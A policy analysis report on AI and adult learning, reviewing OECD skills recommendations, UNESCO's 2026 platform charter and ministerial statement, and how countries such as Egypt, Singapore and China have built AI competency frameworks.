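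On foundation skills, the OECD argues that many adult learning systems as a whole fail disadvantaged people, and that grants and outreach will have limited effect while those systems remain complicated, inflexible or dependent on employers. This is probably the most demanding point in the chapter, because simplifying a system means merging funds and closing offices, which is politically harder than launching another scheme. The OECD gives little detail on how to do it.

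How a lifelong learning scheme splits the cost of courses can determine who uses it. Under one Spanish plan, public money covers 70% of the price of a short course, and the learner or employer pays the rest. On a €500 course, that leaves €150, which is harder to afford for an unemployed cleaner with no employer to pay it than for an accountant.

The recommendation on specialists applies to the fewest people because under 1% of workers need advanced AI skills. The most practical example for adults is Britain's free Skills Bootcamps, which last up to 16 weeks and end with a job interview. The chapter does not report how many participants were hired.

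AI literacy matters to far more adults than advanced training does, and the OECD considers the two equally important. But the chapter takes its definition of AI literacy from a 2020 paper by Long and Magerko instead of the framework by the OECD and the European Commission. That framework had been released about three weeks before the chapter, which still describes it as under development. An official planning an evening class would find two definitions of AI literacy but no set of competencies written for adults.

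The chapter's best advice on AI literacy is about how governments promote it. According to the OECD, they rely heavily on financial incentives for AI skills, although guidance, partnerships and training for trainers reach a wider and more diverse audience. This fits the survey results on barriers, since someone who sees no use for an AI course is more likely to be persuaded by a trusted adviser than by a 30% discount.

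The case for subsidising employers is that firms tend to train less than would benefit the economy as a whole, because a worker they train may leave for a competitor that paid nothing. A subsidy makes up part of the shortfall, and its conditions determine what kind of training it funds. Germany's basic support covers all fees and 75% of wages for most small firms, but only for courses of at least 120 hours. That could pay for a clerk to learn much of a new occupation, but not for a one-day workshop on checking a chatbot's work. Subsidies to employers also do not help freelancers or people whose employers do not want to train them.

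The help for displaced workers follows examples from heavy industry and telecommunications. Belgium spent €2.65 million, partly from an EU fund, to retrain steelworkers in Liège, and Finland helped people who lost their jobs at Nokia to start businesses. Both groups were easy to find because each had worked for one large employer. AI may instead remove one or two jobs at a time in thousands of offices. A programme that starts when a plant closes would miss a bookkeeper whose last three clients switch to software, because she would not appear in a mass redundancy notice.

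Coordination is the least developed recommendation. The chapter opens with a call for policies that "work in tandem" but has no section on how to achieve this. In a separate briefing paper, the OECD (2026) asks governments to align skills policies with wider economic strategies and to share responsibility for retraining with employers and workers. It would be more useful to propose how large each share should be, because otherwise each party can agree with the principle and wait for the others to pay.

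### Ageing and longer careers

Ministers discussed adult skills at the OECD Skills Summit in Istanbul on 27 and 28 April 2026. The issues paper for the meeting, the OECD's *Unlocking Talent Across Generations* (2026), gives the projected decline in the working-age population as the main reason for training adults. The population aged 20 to 64 is projected to fall by 8% across OECD countries between 2023 and 2060, and by 47% in Korea. To maintain living standards, more people will have to work, and for longer.

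The paper describes policies for adults that make courses more accessible and relevant, provide career guidance, and support older people's employment. Much of this overlaps with the other reports, but the paper adds that some countries are converting school buildings for vocational and adult education as pupil numbers fall. It also favours pairing AI-based career guidance with in-person advice for those who need it most. The paper was written to frame the ministers' discussion, so it does not commit any government to these policies.

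A shortage of workers could soften the effects of AI, since people who lose one job would have others to go to. However, the timing may not match, because populations shrink over decades while AI systems improve within months. The open jobs may also not suit the people who need them. A region short of care assistants has work for a 58-year-old translator only if she is able and willing to do it, and she may have to accept much lower pay.

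### How AI can help to write qualifications

Vocational qualifications can take years to update, because employers, unions, teachers and public authorities all take part. The OECD's *Developing Vocational Education and Training with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines whether AI can speed up this work. It draws on surveys of more than 290 people and organisations in 25 countries and on ten country studies that identified 31 uses of AI.

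Suppose a national agency wants to add home battery systems to its qualification for electricians. With the uses that the OECD describes, the work might go as follows:

1. **Finding the change.** AI analyses job advertisements, forecasts and registers of qualifications, and detects growing demand for battery skills. Specialists check the result against what electricians actually do, since small firms often hire without advertising.
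2. **Comparing.** AI matches the new skills with existing standards and finds that a course on solar panels already covers some of them. Experts confirm that similar wording really describes the same skill.
3. **Consulting.** Employers, unions and teachers send in comments, which AI sorts and summarises. Staff check that the summary includes minority objections, and the parties still meet to settle their disagreements.
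4. **Drafting.** AI drafts learning outcomes, such as "isolate and test a battery system safely". Electricians and vocational teachers correct them.
5. **Checking.** AI compares the draft with the national qualifications framework and flags gaps, repetition and outcomes at the wrong level. Staff decide which of these need changes.
6. **Approving.** The responsible bodies approve the final text and answer for it.

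No country in the study relies on AI for the whole process. Germany uses it mainly in the early steps, to analyse the labour market and map skills. Estonia has used it during consultation to combine the views of different groups. The OECD considers Estonia one of the countries best placed to go beyond small pilots, because it has good data and an established system for forecasting skill needs.

In the Dutch pilot, staff at SBB, which connects vocational education with employers, use SBB-Chat, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4, to help write qualifications and manage the process. The Netherlands is also moving towards a secure platform that several institutions can share, with vocational teachers validating the output. In the Swiss pilot, the information technology sector has made customised GPT models for particular occupations to help design course modules.

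The OECD sets out five principles for such work. AI should support expert judgement and collective decisions, and people and institutions must remain responsible for the outcome. Everyone involved should know when and why AI is used. Well-resourced organisations should not gain an unfair advantage, and participants may choose not to use AI. The data must be sound and secure, which matters when a draft contains unpublished or commercially sensitive material.

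The third step carries the greatest risk, because a busy committee may read the AI summary instead of meeting. The OECD warns against letting AI output replace dialogue. Employers trust a qualification partly because their representatives debated it, so one that nobody debated may be worth less to the person who holds it.

The surveys and case studies describe what agencies are trying but don't measure how much time AI saves. An agency could measure this by giving two teams the same revision, one with AI and one without, and comparing the hours they spent and the errors that outside experts found. AI may save less time than its drafting speed suggests, because it cannot make employers and unions agree sooner. Adults would benefit only if colleges had the teachers and equipment for the new module.

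### Will AI change work or remove it?

According to the introduction to *Skills in the AI Age*, AI can take over routine tasks and free people for more valuable ones, but it may replace jobs that consist largely of predictable, repetitive tasks (OECD). In the summary by MLex's *Governments must help workers better adapt to changes in AI age* (2026), the report's overall position is that AI often complements human labour rather than replacing it.

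Employment data provide the best support for this. The OECD's June 2026 *Economic Outlook* found "no signs of widespread labour displacement" at the industry level from firms' adoption of AI. Outsource Accelerator's *Digital skills shortage is the real AI bottleneck* (2026) reports that vacancies grew faster in industries exposed to AI than in others. These data are better evidence than any test of an AI system of whether people were losing their jobs in large numbers by mid-2026.

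Industry-level data can miss a shrinking occupation when the industry as a whole is growing, as when a bank hires engineers and stops hiring clerks. Vacancy data also capture little freelance work. A shop owner who once paid an illustrator for a poster and now uses AI has not dismissed anyone or withdrawn a job advertisement.

The OECD's emphasis on routine tasks has aged worse. In August 2026, the European Training Foundation, an EU agency, wrote in *Changing landscape of skills in the age of AI* that AI could carry out many tasks once reserved for people, including "non-routine intellectual work". Social skills, often thought safe from automation, may not be fully protected either. The OECD reports that 20% of managers in Germany, France, Italy and Spain believed that software for managing staff reduced their need for empathy, while 12% believed it increased that need.

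Stronger evidence came in November from the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete freelance projects that clients had paid for at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic, an American AI company, reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. Two other leading models scored about 21%.

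Most jobs involve more than finishing projects. An employee also works out what a client really wants, deals with colleagues and takes the blame for mistakes, and an electrician has to be in the building. Fable 5.2 also failed on more than half the projects, so somebody still has to check its work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. If they are right, employment may stay fairly stable for years after AI becomes able to do much of the work.

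Even so, the success rate rose about sixteenfold in 13 months. A ministry that starts planning a two-year retraining course now will probably see its first graduates in 2029 or later. It cannot safely assume that work AI could not do in 2026 will still need people by then. The OECD's premise is now a forecast of how employers will behave, and the limits of the technology support it much less than before.

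The premise could fail partly or completely. In a partial failure, AI would remove many office jobs while hospitals and building firms still needed staff. Retraining, career guidance, recognition of prior learning and faster updates to vocational qualifications would matter more than they do today. Employer-led training would suffer most, because a firm that is closing its accounts department has little reason to train its staff there. Governments would have to pay for more of the training. Courses for AI specialists would remain a narrow and risky route, since AI is also becoming good at technical work.

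If total demand for workers fell, retraining would lose much of its value. If 100 former clerks were competing for 60 suitable vacancies, good courses might affect who got the jobs and how well they did them, but 40 people would still be out of work. Of the OECD's measures for displaced workers, unemployment insurance would help these 40 most. But it mainly supports people between jobs, so governments would need to extend it or add something more lasting. In its 2021 Recommendation, UNESCO had already asked governments to explore a safety net for people who cannot be retrained.

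Foundation skills and AI literacy would still matter even then, because people without a job still have to read a tenancy agreement, notice when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and decide how to vote. Learning accounts and paid leave could also continue if governments separated them from employment and let people use them for any subject. The economic case would be weaker, and employers would have little reason to contribute, so adult education would depend on whether voters thought it worth funding for its own sake.

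## UNESCO's ministerial statement and platform charter, 2026

While the OECD was advising governments on how to train adults for changing jobs, UNESCO turned to the conditions under which education systems should accept AI at all. Its earlier advice mostly covered how to use AI well, though in its 2023 guidance it already advised schools and universities to check tools first. In 2026 UNESCO and its partners gave more attention to contracts, costs and ways to stop using a system, mainly in a charter for public learning platforms and a statement by education ministers. Neither text is binding, and both concentrate on children, but many of the conditions would protect adults just as well.

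### Debate in 2025

UNESCO's 2025 publications were still mainly contributions to a debate. They included a report on learners' rights and *AI and the future of education*, an anthology of 21 think pieces on subjects from outdated exams to the ethics of care. The anthology's catalogue entry (UNESCO, 2025) lists lifelong learning and non-formal education among the levels covered, but it also lists almost every other level, so it gives little idea of how much the book offers adults.

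At that September's Digital Learning Week, UNESCO's annual conference on technology in education, the International Task Force on Teachers for Education 2030 launched *Strengthening teacher agency in the age of AI*, a position paper on teachers' power to make their own professional decisions. Its main principle is that "teachers, not technology, must lead". The paper describes AI as useful to teachers if they are supported by sound policy, ethical principles and good professional training. A year later, ministers made teacher training a precondition for AI in education. The task force may have influenced them, but UNESCO and the teachers' unions had been asking for such training since at least 2023.

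### What counts as a public platform

UNESCO wrote the Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms with UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology. They invited comments on a draft from December 2025 to February 2026, according to their *Public Consultation*. ITU reports that they launched the final text in Helsinki on 19 March.

The three organisations wrote the Charter with advice from 14 outside experts and from countries that already run such platforms. Despite its name, it is not a document that states sign. UNICEF (2026) called it a "roadmap", and ITU later used a weightier term, "normative reference". The Charter calls its principles "signposts", and education authorities decide how to apply them. In practice, it has the same standing as UNESCO's other staff guidance.

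UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU's *Charter for Public Digital Learning Platforms* (2026) defines a platform as a digital space that brings together content, technology, people and learning activities, much as a school does. A platform is public only if a public authority controls or closely oversees it. With rare exceptions, public money should pay for most or all of it, and its data should stay under national jurisdiction. Companies may still help to build or run it.

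A ministry's online textbook library would therefore count even if a contractor built it, but a free commercial chatbot would not, even if every student in the country used it. A commercial learning app licensed by the ministry is a harder case, because the ministry pays but the company usually controls the software. It would probably qualify only if the contract gave the ministry real power over its design and data.

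### What governments should do

The Charter has seven principles, under which a platform should be public, inclusive, pedagogical, complementary, open, focused and trustworthy. Much of the advice beneath these headings is practical. Governments should:

- employ and train civil servants who can build, run and improve the platform
- build it from separate components, so that they can replace one supplier's part without starting again
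- let people use learning content without logging in
- make it work on cheap phones and poor connections, with material to download
- take responsibility for safety themselves, instead of asking users to accept pages of terms and conditions
- begin with one or two realistic goals, such as a well-organised library of textbooks

The wording is firmer on generative AI. If a platform includes a chatbot, governments "must ensure" rigorous and continuous testing for accuracy, safety, and suitability for users' age and culture. The chatbot should be limited to educational use, leave some of the thinking to students, and not act as a companion. Teachers and other users should be able to review and overrule its decisions.

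Continuous testing is probably the most expensive of these conditions. Few small countries could keep it up alone, though neighbours using the same product could share results.

Some of the aims also conflict. UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU want governments to study how different groups use a platform and what they learn from it, but people who use it without logging in leave little evidence of either. A ministry could collect some of this evidence by asking a sample of volunteers to create accounts and take short tests. The Charter also mentions evidence on screen time and group learning but names no studies, so a ministry would have to look elsewhere to judge how strong that evidence is.

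### Adults on a platform for schools

UNESCO, UNICEF and ITU include adult learners, but their "primary focus" is primary and secondary education. They give a "lesser focus" to non-formal lifelong learning and to vocational, professional and higher education. They also list libraries, museums and vocational schools among the institutions that a platform can help.

Several of the design rules suit adults well. A cleaner who wants to improve her reading could open a lesson on an old phone during her bus ride, without an account or an identity number. The platform should also help people with limited digital skills without requiring them to take a computer course first.

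But the Charter assumes that a platform supports teachers and supplements in-person lessons, and the cleaner may have neither. She would need a way to find her level, preferably a person to contact when she got stuck, and texts written for adults, since learning to read from children's stories at 45 is discouraging. A ministry with a good school platform could add all this without rebuilding the technology. The advice to begin with one or two goals is sensible, but in most countries it probably means that adults come later.

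### Eight priorities from education ministers

The next Digital Learning Week took place in Paris from 8 to 11 September 2026, under the theme "Facts. Frictions. Frontiers. Education in the Age of AI", according to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO’s 2026 Digital Learning Week to Take Place in Paris*. allAfrica's *Congo-Brazzaville* (2026) reported that UNESCO wanted to use the week to strengthen safeguards on AI. On the first day, ministers adopted a statement on safeguarding education as a common good in the age of AI.

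Reports differ on how many countries supported the ministerial statement. Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, says that ministers from 25 countries signed, and names Brazil, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Honduras. Two weeks later, *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (穆, 2026), a report for a Chinese education newspaper, gave the number as 23, citing UNESCO's website. The lower figure is probably safer, because it comes from UNESCO and EFE wrote within hours of the event. Neither report lists all the signatories. On either count, about one in eight of UNESCO's member states took part.

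The table lists the eight priorities as 穆 summarises them. The second column applies each to an imaginary adult college that wants an AI tutor for its language classes.

| Ministers' priority | What it could mean for the college |
|---|---|
| Conditions of use that serve the public interest, including systems that outsiders can audit and data that users can move | Experts can test the tutor and inspect its records; the college can transfer learners' work to another product |
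| Digital, media and AI literacy, so that learners and teachers use AI critically | Learners practise catching the tutor's mistakes |
| Teacher training as a precondition for developing, deploying and using AI | Staff complete their training before any class uses the tutor |
| AI that suits the age, development and individual needs of children and young people | No direct application |
| Better governance of education data, including data that AI systems derive | The college controls the tutor's guesses about learners, such as who may drop out, as well as their recordings |
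| Inclusive and multilingual design as a firm requirement | The tutor works for a Somali speaker and for someone with poor sight |
| An assessment of all costs before adoption | The budget covers more than the licence |
| The capacity to evaluate and monitor AI systems and, when necessary, stop using them | The college can withdraw the tutor in the middle of a course and carry on teaching |

An auditor has to know which version of the model is running and have permission to test it, perhaps by putting the same 500 questions to it after every update and counting the errors. A ministry can require this access in a national contract, but a college with 300 learners would depend on such a contract or on audits that others publish.

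The requirement to train teachers before deployment would change current practice the most. In 2024, most teachers had not been trained on AI, so a strict version of the requirement would keep new systems out of most classrooms until teachers were trained. The delay might be longer in adult education, where many tutors would have to train unpaid.

### The cost of buying a system and leaving it

Ministers want governments to estimate the full cost of an AI system in advance. According to 穆, this cost includes internet connections, hardware, local adaptation, exchange-rate risk, teacher training, and switching systems.

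Suppose a supplier offers a ministry an AI tutor for three years at $1 million a year. After the first year, the national currency loses a fifth of its value against the dollar, so each remaining payment costs 25% more in local money. The table lists all costs in dollars at the original exchange rate.

| Item | Cost over three years |
|---|---|
| Licence at the original exchange rate | $3.0 million |
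| Extra cost after the currency falls | $0.5 million |
| Connections and devices | $1.5 million |
| Local languages and curriculum | $0.4 million |
| Teacher training | $0.8 million |
| Moving records and staff to another system at the end | $0.3 million |
| Total | $6.5 million |

The figures are invented, but the total is more than twice the supplier's price. A ministry that budgeted only for the licence would probably cut the training first. A full estimate might show that the same money would do more good spent on extra tutors.

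The last item also affects whether a ministry can stop using a system in practice. If learners' records exist only in the supplier's format, withdrawing a bad product could wipe out two years of progress reports, and officials might keep the product rather than lose them. Portable data and a budget for leaving make withdrawal a more realistic option.

Ministers committed to building that power, which is weaker than promising to use it. 穆's summary gives no threshold for "when necessary". A government could set its own, for example by suspending an AI tutor if more than 2% of answers in a monthly sample were seriously wrong.

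A reasonable objection to this approach is that strict conditions could leave ministries more dependent on the biggest suppliers. Large companies can afford audits, support for several languages and full cost studies more easily than a small firm with a good literacy app. Strict conditions could also give a cautious ministry an excuse to do nothing while learners use free chatbots with no safeguards. One answer is to match the conditions to the stakes, with light checks for a vocabulary game and full audits for software that grades exams.

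### What the statement offers adults

EFE described the statement as a way to protect children's interests and cognitive development, and teachers' rights. In 穆's summary, however, only the priority on age is limited to the young. The other priorities refer to learners, teachers or users in general, so a government could also apply them to adult colleges.

They offer much less to adults who study alone with a free chatbot, because most of the conditions, like UNESCO's earlier safeguards, apply only when a public body chooses a system. A public platform might give these adults a better tool. The priority on AI literacy covers only learners and teachers, while UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the ethics of AI promised it to the whole public. The summary mentions no money for adult education.

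### The consultation that closed in October

UNESCO also held a global consultation on education in the age of AI. Downes (2026), in *Global consultation on education in the age of AI*, an entry on a Canadian blog about online learning, drew attention to it on 17 September, four weeks before responses were due on 15 October. UNESCO had released background papers on seven themes:

- sustaining education as a common good
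- digital and AI sovereignty, or a country's control over the technology its education system depends on
- AI suited to learners' ages
- learners' safety
- the procurement of AI for education
- the total cost of owning a system
- explainable AI, meaning systems whose results people can understand and question

Most of these themes also appear in the ministers' statement, and none is specifically about adults. Downes called the deadline short. A ministry or a technology company has staff who can answer in a few weeks, but a network of volunteer literacy tutors may not meet that often. El Plural's *La UNESCO advierte sobre la inteligencia artificial en las aulas* (2026) reports that in late October UNESCO warned that adding digital tools is not enough, and that their quality, their risks and the responsibility of public authorities matter more.

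As of early December 2026, it was unclear which instrument, if any, would follow. The themes of procurement and cost would suit practical guidance for buyers, which UNESCO's staff could publish within months. But if the General Conference asked for a formal recommendation at its next ordinary session, in 2027, it could normally adopt the text in 2029 at the earliest.

Disagreements among UNESCO's members could also block stronger rules. *Artificial intelligence as a site of global educational governance* (Scapin, 2026) summarises a journal article that found tensions between human rights principles, governments' priorities, rapid digital change and the influence of large technology companies. For example, a government that wants a national deal with an AI company may not want a rule that lets outsiders audit the company's product.

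### The United States' departure

The United States announced in July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026 (UN News, *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency*, 2025). In early December 2026 it was still a member, and there was no sign of a reversal. This will be its third departure (Smithsonian Magazine, *The US Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time*).

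Brookings' *What the US loses by exiting UNESCO* puts the American share of UNESCO's annual budget at about 8%. If UNESCO spread the loss evenly, a team of 50 people would lose four, which would slow the work on AI but not end it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, UNESCO had expected the US decision to leave and found other sources of money. The lost funding is separate from the $4.26 billion that the United States owed the UN's regular and peacekeeping budgets at the end of September, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026).

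UNESCO may come to rely more on partners that fund particular projects. Chinese organisations funded two of its main publications in this field, the 2021 guide for ministries and the DELTA framework for adult educators. Funders can influence which subjects UNESCO covers, though this doesn't prove that the Chinese organisations shaped the advice. US critics of withdrawal have argued that it helps China. IGCC's *Here We Go Again* describes a Senate hearing at which Michael Waltz, then the nominee for ambassador to the UN, agreed that countering China was "absolutely critical" and noted China's efforts to define technical standards.

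The effect on UNESCO's reach is harder to predict. The United States was also outside the organisation in 2021, when its members adopted the Recommendation on the ethics of AI, so UNESCO can produce standards without it. American colleges and state governments can still use UNESCO's published guidance. But the federal government will have no vote on future recommendations and no duty to report on them, although many of the companies whose products ministers want to audit are American. Brazil or Egypt could still demand an audit in a contract with one of those companies, but after December neither could press the US government about it as a fellow member of UNESCO.

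## How governments have used UNESCO's guidance

UNESCO's guidance is not binding, so evidence of its influence has to come from governments' own documents. Several governments have published AI frameworks for schools, and Singapore has one for adult educators. The table sorts the main cases by how well their link to UNESCO is documented.

| Country | Document | Link with UNESCO | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
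| Egypt | AI competency framework for teachers, July 2026 | Adaptation, according to a minister | Schoolteachers |
| Singapore | Taxonomy of digital and AI skills | Citation, with UNESCO's contribution described | Adult educators |
| Lebanon | AI competency framework, October 2025 | Citation | Schools |
| Croatia, Australia, Ireland | National guidance on AI in schools | Not established | Schools |
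| China | AI literacy framework, November 2026 | Parallel policy | School pupils |

### Egypt's framework for teachers

Egypt is the clearest case of a government adapting UNESCO's guidance. Its education minister, Mohamed Abdel Latif, said that work on a national AI competency framework for teachers began after UNESCO launched its own at Digital Learning Week in 2024. A national consultation followed in 2025, according to the EU training agency ETF. That October, the education and communications ministries endorsed the framework at a workshop with UNESCO's Cairo office (TechAfrica News, *Egypt Endorses National AI Competency Framework for Teachers with UNESCO*, 2025). Abdel Latif was still discussing the launch with UNESCO in June 2026 (Egypt Independent, *Egypt, UNESCO discuss expanding cooperation on education reform*, 2026). Egypt launched the framework in July, about 22 months after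 work began, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Launches National AI Competency Framework for Teachers to Advance Digital Education* (2026).

Egypt's communications minister, Amr Talaat, said at the October workshop that the country had adapted UNESCO's framework to its culture, its education system and the second edition of its national AI strategy.

It is harder to tell what officials changed. UNESCO's framework for teachers has five dimensions, including AI pedagogy and professional learning. Abdel Latif named only four pillars: putting people before technology, using AI ethically, mastering AI technologies, and designing AI systems that serve educational aims. These match the four areas of UNESCO's framework for *students*, in the same order. Egyptian officials may have combined the two frameworks, or he may have been speaking loosely. If his list is accurate, professional learning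 is no longer a separate part of the framework, and teachers who want more training have lost a useful argument for it. Neither TechAfrica News nor MEA Tech Watch lists the competencies, so their reports don't show how many of UNESCO's 15 Egypt kept.

AI lessons began in the 2025/26 school year, in lower secondary schools and the first year of upper secondary, so some teachers had taught the subject for a year before the government launched the standard for their own skills. UNESCO recommends the reverse order, and Miao's 2026 slides, *Human-centred AI competency development*, list training and support for teachers as a precondition for using AI effectively in education.

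The reports on Egypt's framework discuss no adults other than schoolteachers. They do not mention literacy tutors, although Egyptian tutors had helped test DELTA. In April 2026 the French University of Egypt began training its staff in line with UNESCO's original framework, according to Jumelages-Partenariats' *Egypt/EWU takes key step in integrating AI to serve higher education* (2026). The French foreign ministry funds the regional project behind the courses. Egypt's schools and at least one of its universities are therefore using different versions of the framework.

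### Huawei's role in Egypt

The news reports contain no information about who paid for Egypt's framework. Support may have come from Technology-enabled Open Schools for All, a programme UNESCO runs with the Chinese technology company Huawei. Whitehead (2026) tags the launch with the programme's name in *Egypt Launches Nationally Contextualized AI Competency Framework for Teachers Under UNESCO Partnership*. At the October workshop, Nuria Sanz, director of UNESCO's Cairo office, praised the ministries' cooperation with UNESCO under the programme, which supports teacher training and remote learning centres.

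Huawei (2024) announced that the programme's second phase would run from 2024 to 2027 in Egypt, Brazil and Thailand. In Egypt, it planned to train more teachers in digital skills. The first phase there had set up a distance learning centre and, by Huawei's count, benefited 950,000 educators. Huawei mentions no AI framework for Egypt, but it lists a teachers' competency framework on digital technology among the first phase's results in Ghana, so the programme has helped produce a similar document before.

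On this evidence, the programme probably contributed something in Egypt, most likely to training. There is no proof that Huawei paid for the framework or influenced its wording. A researcher could settle whether Huawei paid with a budget or a grant agreement, but would need the drafts to settle whether the company influenced the wording.

The role of companies in the training is better documented. Talaat named HP, Microsoft, IBM and Huawei as partners that would provide specialised AI courses for teachers and students. Huawei also offers a free online AI course in Arabic and English that is open to people of any age or profession and requires no technical knowledge (MEA Tech Watch, *Huawei Partners with Egyptian Universities to Launch AI Program*). An education specialist at UNESCO's Cairo office praised UNESCO's partnership with Huawei in connection with the course.

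A 50-year-old shopkeeper in Aswan could take Huawei's course today, while the national framework offers her nothing directly. This access benefits her, but it also means that a company that sells AI products may decide what she first learns about AI, including how much she hears about its faults.

### Singapore's taxonomy for adult educators

Singapore's Institute for Adult Learning has written a national standard for the digital skills of people who teach adults, the *AE Digital and AI Proficiency Taxonomy (ADAPT)*. According to ADAPT, the sector had no common definition of digital competence, so educators could not easily identify gaps in their skills. ADAPT has four domains, including teaching, assessment and digital literacy, with basic, intermediate and advanced levels.

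IAL explains what it took from each source for ADAPT, which few governments do. The domains and the idea of levels came from DigCompEdu, the EU's 2017 framework of digital skills for educators. A 2018 UNESCO framework on information technology informed how ADAPT connects digital skills with professional practice. UNESCO's 2024 framework for teachers guided ADAPT's human-centred approach to AI and its ethical principles. IAL also used TPACK, an academic model in which good teaching with technology depends on knowing the tool, the teaching method and the subject together.

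ADAPT therefore cites UNESCO's AI framework, and does so more informatively than a footnote would. If it adapts any framework, it is the EU's, which supplied the structure.

The two institutions' entries on ethics show how much changed along the way. The UNESCO column follows Miao's outline.

| Level | UNESCO: ethics of AI | Singapore: ethical data use |
|---|---|---|
| First | Examine real ethical controversies; learn the main principles and how they relate to regulations; argue for inclusive use | Check a tool's privacy settings before using it; follow the institution's rules on learners' data |
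| Second | Know the main threats to safety and the usual legal duties; comply with local regulations | Remove identifying details before analysing data; tell learners how AI systems use their data |
| Third | Investigate AI's effects on society; examine platforms' guidance for users critically; help to draft or amend ethical rules | Write and argue for institutional policies; work with specialists to audit assessment systems for bias; involve learners in discussions |

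The UNESCO and IAL frameworks are most similar at the third level, where UNESCO's competency is "co-creating ethical rules" and an advanced educator in Singapore "formulates and advocates for institutional policies". But UNESCO asks teachers to think about how AI affects society, while IAL asks them to look after their own learners.

IAL's version is easier to check than UNESCO's. A college manager can see whether a tutor removed names from a spreadsheet before uploading it, but would struggle to assess how well the tutor had inquired into AI's effects on society. But a tutor could follow every rule in the Singaporean entry without asking whose interests a platform's own instructions serve, a question tutors are expected to ask at UNESCO's third level.

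UNESCO's principles also include protecting teachers' rights and promoting climate-friendly AI. IAL's four guiding principles include neither, although one keeps educators in charge of teaching decisions. A freelance tutor who objects to software that records her classes would find more support in UNESCO's principles than in IAL's.

IAL's most useful addition for adult learners is a competency in teaching them about AI. At the basic level, an educator explains what AI is through everyday examples. At the advanced level, the educator designs activities in which learners examine AI's output and find its limits. DELTA has no such competency, so a tutor planning to teach pensioners about chatbots would get more help from ADAPT. Both frameworks start from the theory of how adults learn, but IAL does not list DELTA as a source. ADAPT is undated, and IAL may have finished it before DELTA came out.

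### Citations and possible citations

Lebanon's Centre for Educational Research and Development states that its AI framework is "grounded in key international references", including UNESCO's 2024 competency framework (CRDP, 2025). The AI framework is part of a national curriculum reform. Digital literacy is one of nine competencies that run across all subjects, and a new learning area called Technology and Professions extends from kindergarten to the last year of school. The Centre used UNESCO's framework as a reference for its AI goals, but the curriculum around those goals was its own. The curriculum is for schools and does not cover adults.

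Other governments are at an earlier stage. UNESCO and the KIX Africa 21 Hub, a regional education network, are helping African countries develop national AI competency frameworks, and TechAfrica News (2025) places Côte d'Ivoire among the first in its region. In Laos, a UNESCO project page, *ai competencies for teachers*, argues for a local version of the framework for teachers. Both efforts could lead to adaptation, but they are still support projects rather than national policies.

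Croatia, Australia and Ireland are richer countries whose guidance might look like UNESCO's, but evidence of a link is missing. Cedefop's *Croatia* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the Croatian Academic and Research Network published guidelines on responsible use of AI in primary and secondary schools. Australia has a framework for generative AI in schools, with six principles that include privacy and human oversight. Ireland issued guidance for schools in 2025 to accompany its revised national AI strategy. The Australian and Irish examples come from *Examples of country strategies and frameworks on generative AI in education*, a blog post that seems to reproduce an annex from an OECD report.

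UNESCO's advice also includes privacy and human oversight, but so does nearly everyone else's. The blog post covers UNESCO's publications in a separate entry and does not connect them with either country.

For Croatia and Ireland, the EU's AI Act is another possible explanation. According to the same post, national strategies in the EU increasingly follow the Act, which is binding law. A Croatian rule on human oversight could have come from the Act, from UNESCO or from Croatian officials themselves.

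None of the three documents is designed for adult education. Croatia's comes closest because it includes vocational education, but only at secondary level, where most students are teenagers.

### China's framework for schools

On 30 November 2026, China's education ministry released an AI literacy framework with 12 indicators in four areas, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). UNESCO's framework for students also has 12 competencies in four areas, but this similarity doesn't by itself prove that China borrowed from UNESCO.

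But the areas differ. China's are values, knowledge, skills and thinking, while two of UNESCO's four are technical. The stages are more alike. Chinese pupils explore AI in primary school, learn to understand and apply it in junior high school, and combine and innovate in senior high school. UNESCO's levels are Understand, Apply and Create. However, curricula in many subjects move from trying things out to making something new, so this resemblance is weak evidence too.

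China also had a domestic model. Ross (2026), in *How Does China Define AI Literacy for Students?*, found that Chinese guidelines from 2025 already used the same four dimensions. National curriculum standards from 2022 included a module on AI and society for grades 7 to 9, two years before UNESCO published its framework for students. Ross read the documents in AI translation, but a list of four headings is unlikely to be mistranslated.

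徐笑笑 described the OECD and European Commission's AI literacy framework in China Education Daily in July 2026, five months before the Chinese framework appeared. The ministry's officials could well have read it. In Global Times's account, though, the official who presented the Chinese framework named no foreign source. The official mentioned "several countries" that had made AI literacy a central aim of schooling, and said that China's version suited its national conditions and would contribute Chinese approaches to AI education elsewhere.

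The available evidence suggests that China's policy developed in parallel with UNESCO's guidance rather than because of it. China may even have influenced UNESCO, since Miao's slides trace the country's AI-related school curricula back to 2004 and present them to an international audience.

China's ministry also asks for more than UNESCO does. Local authorities must include AI literacy in their assessments of pupils and of education quality, and regularly monitor for misuse to prevent it. The assessments give Chinese schools a stronger reason to teach AI literacy, but may also lead them to teach whatever is easiest to assess. The framework covers only pupils.

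### DELTA in the countries that helped to write it

China, Egypt, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Nepal, the Philippines, Uganda and Zimbabwe nominated working groups for DELTA. It is unclear what their governments have done with it since October 2025.

Egypt's 22-month effort for schoolteachers gives a rough idea of how long a country might need to publish its own version of DELTA. A country that began when DELTA came out and took the same time would finish in August 2027.

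The new Egyptian and Chinese frameworks are for schools, so they don't show whether DELTA is being used. It would be better to check the organisations that the working groups came from, such as Kenya's community learning centres or China's open universities, because they could start using DELTA in their own courses without waiting for the government to act.

### Thirty-eight frameworks and fifty countries

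In October 2026 the UNESCO Institute for Information Technologies in Education and Shanghai Open University released a review of 38 frameworks for teachers' AI skills from around the world (江). Only seven countries had a framework or programme of this kind in 2022. The number has clearly grown fast, but the 2022 figure counts countries and the 2026 figure counts frameworks, some of which may come from the same country or from bodies other than governments.

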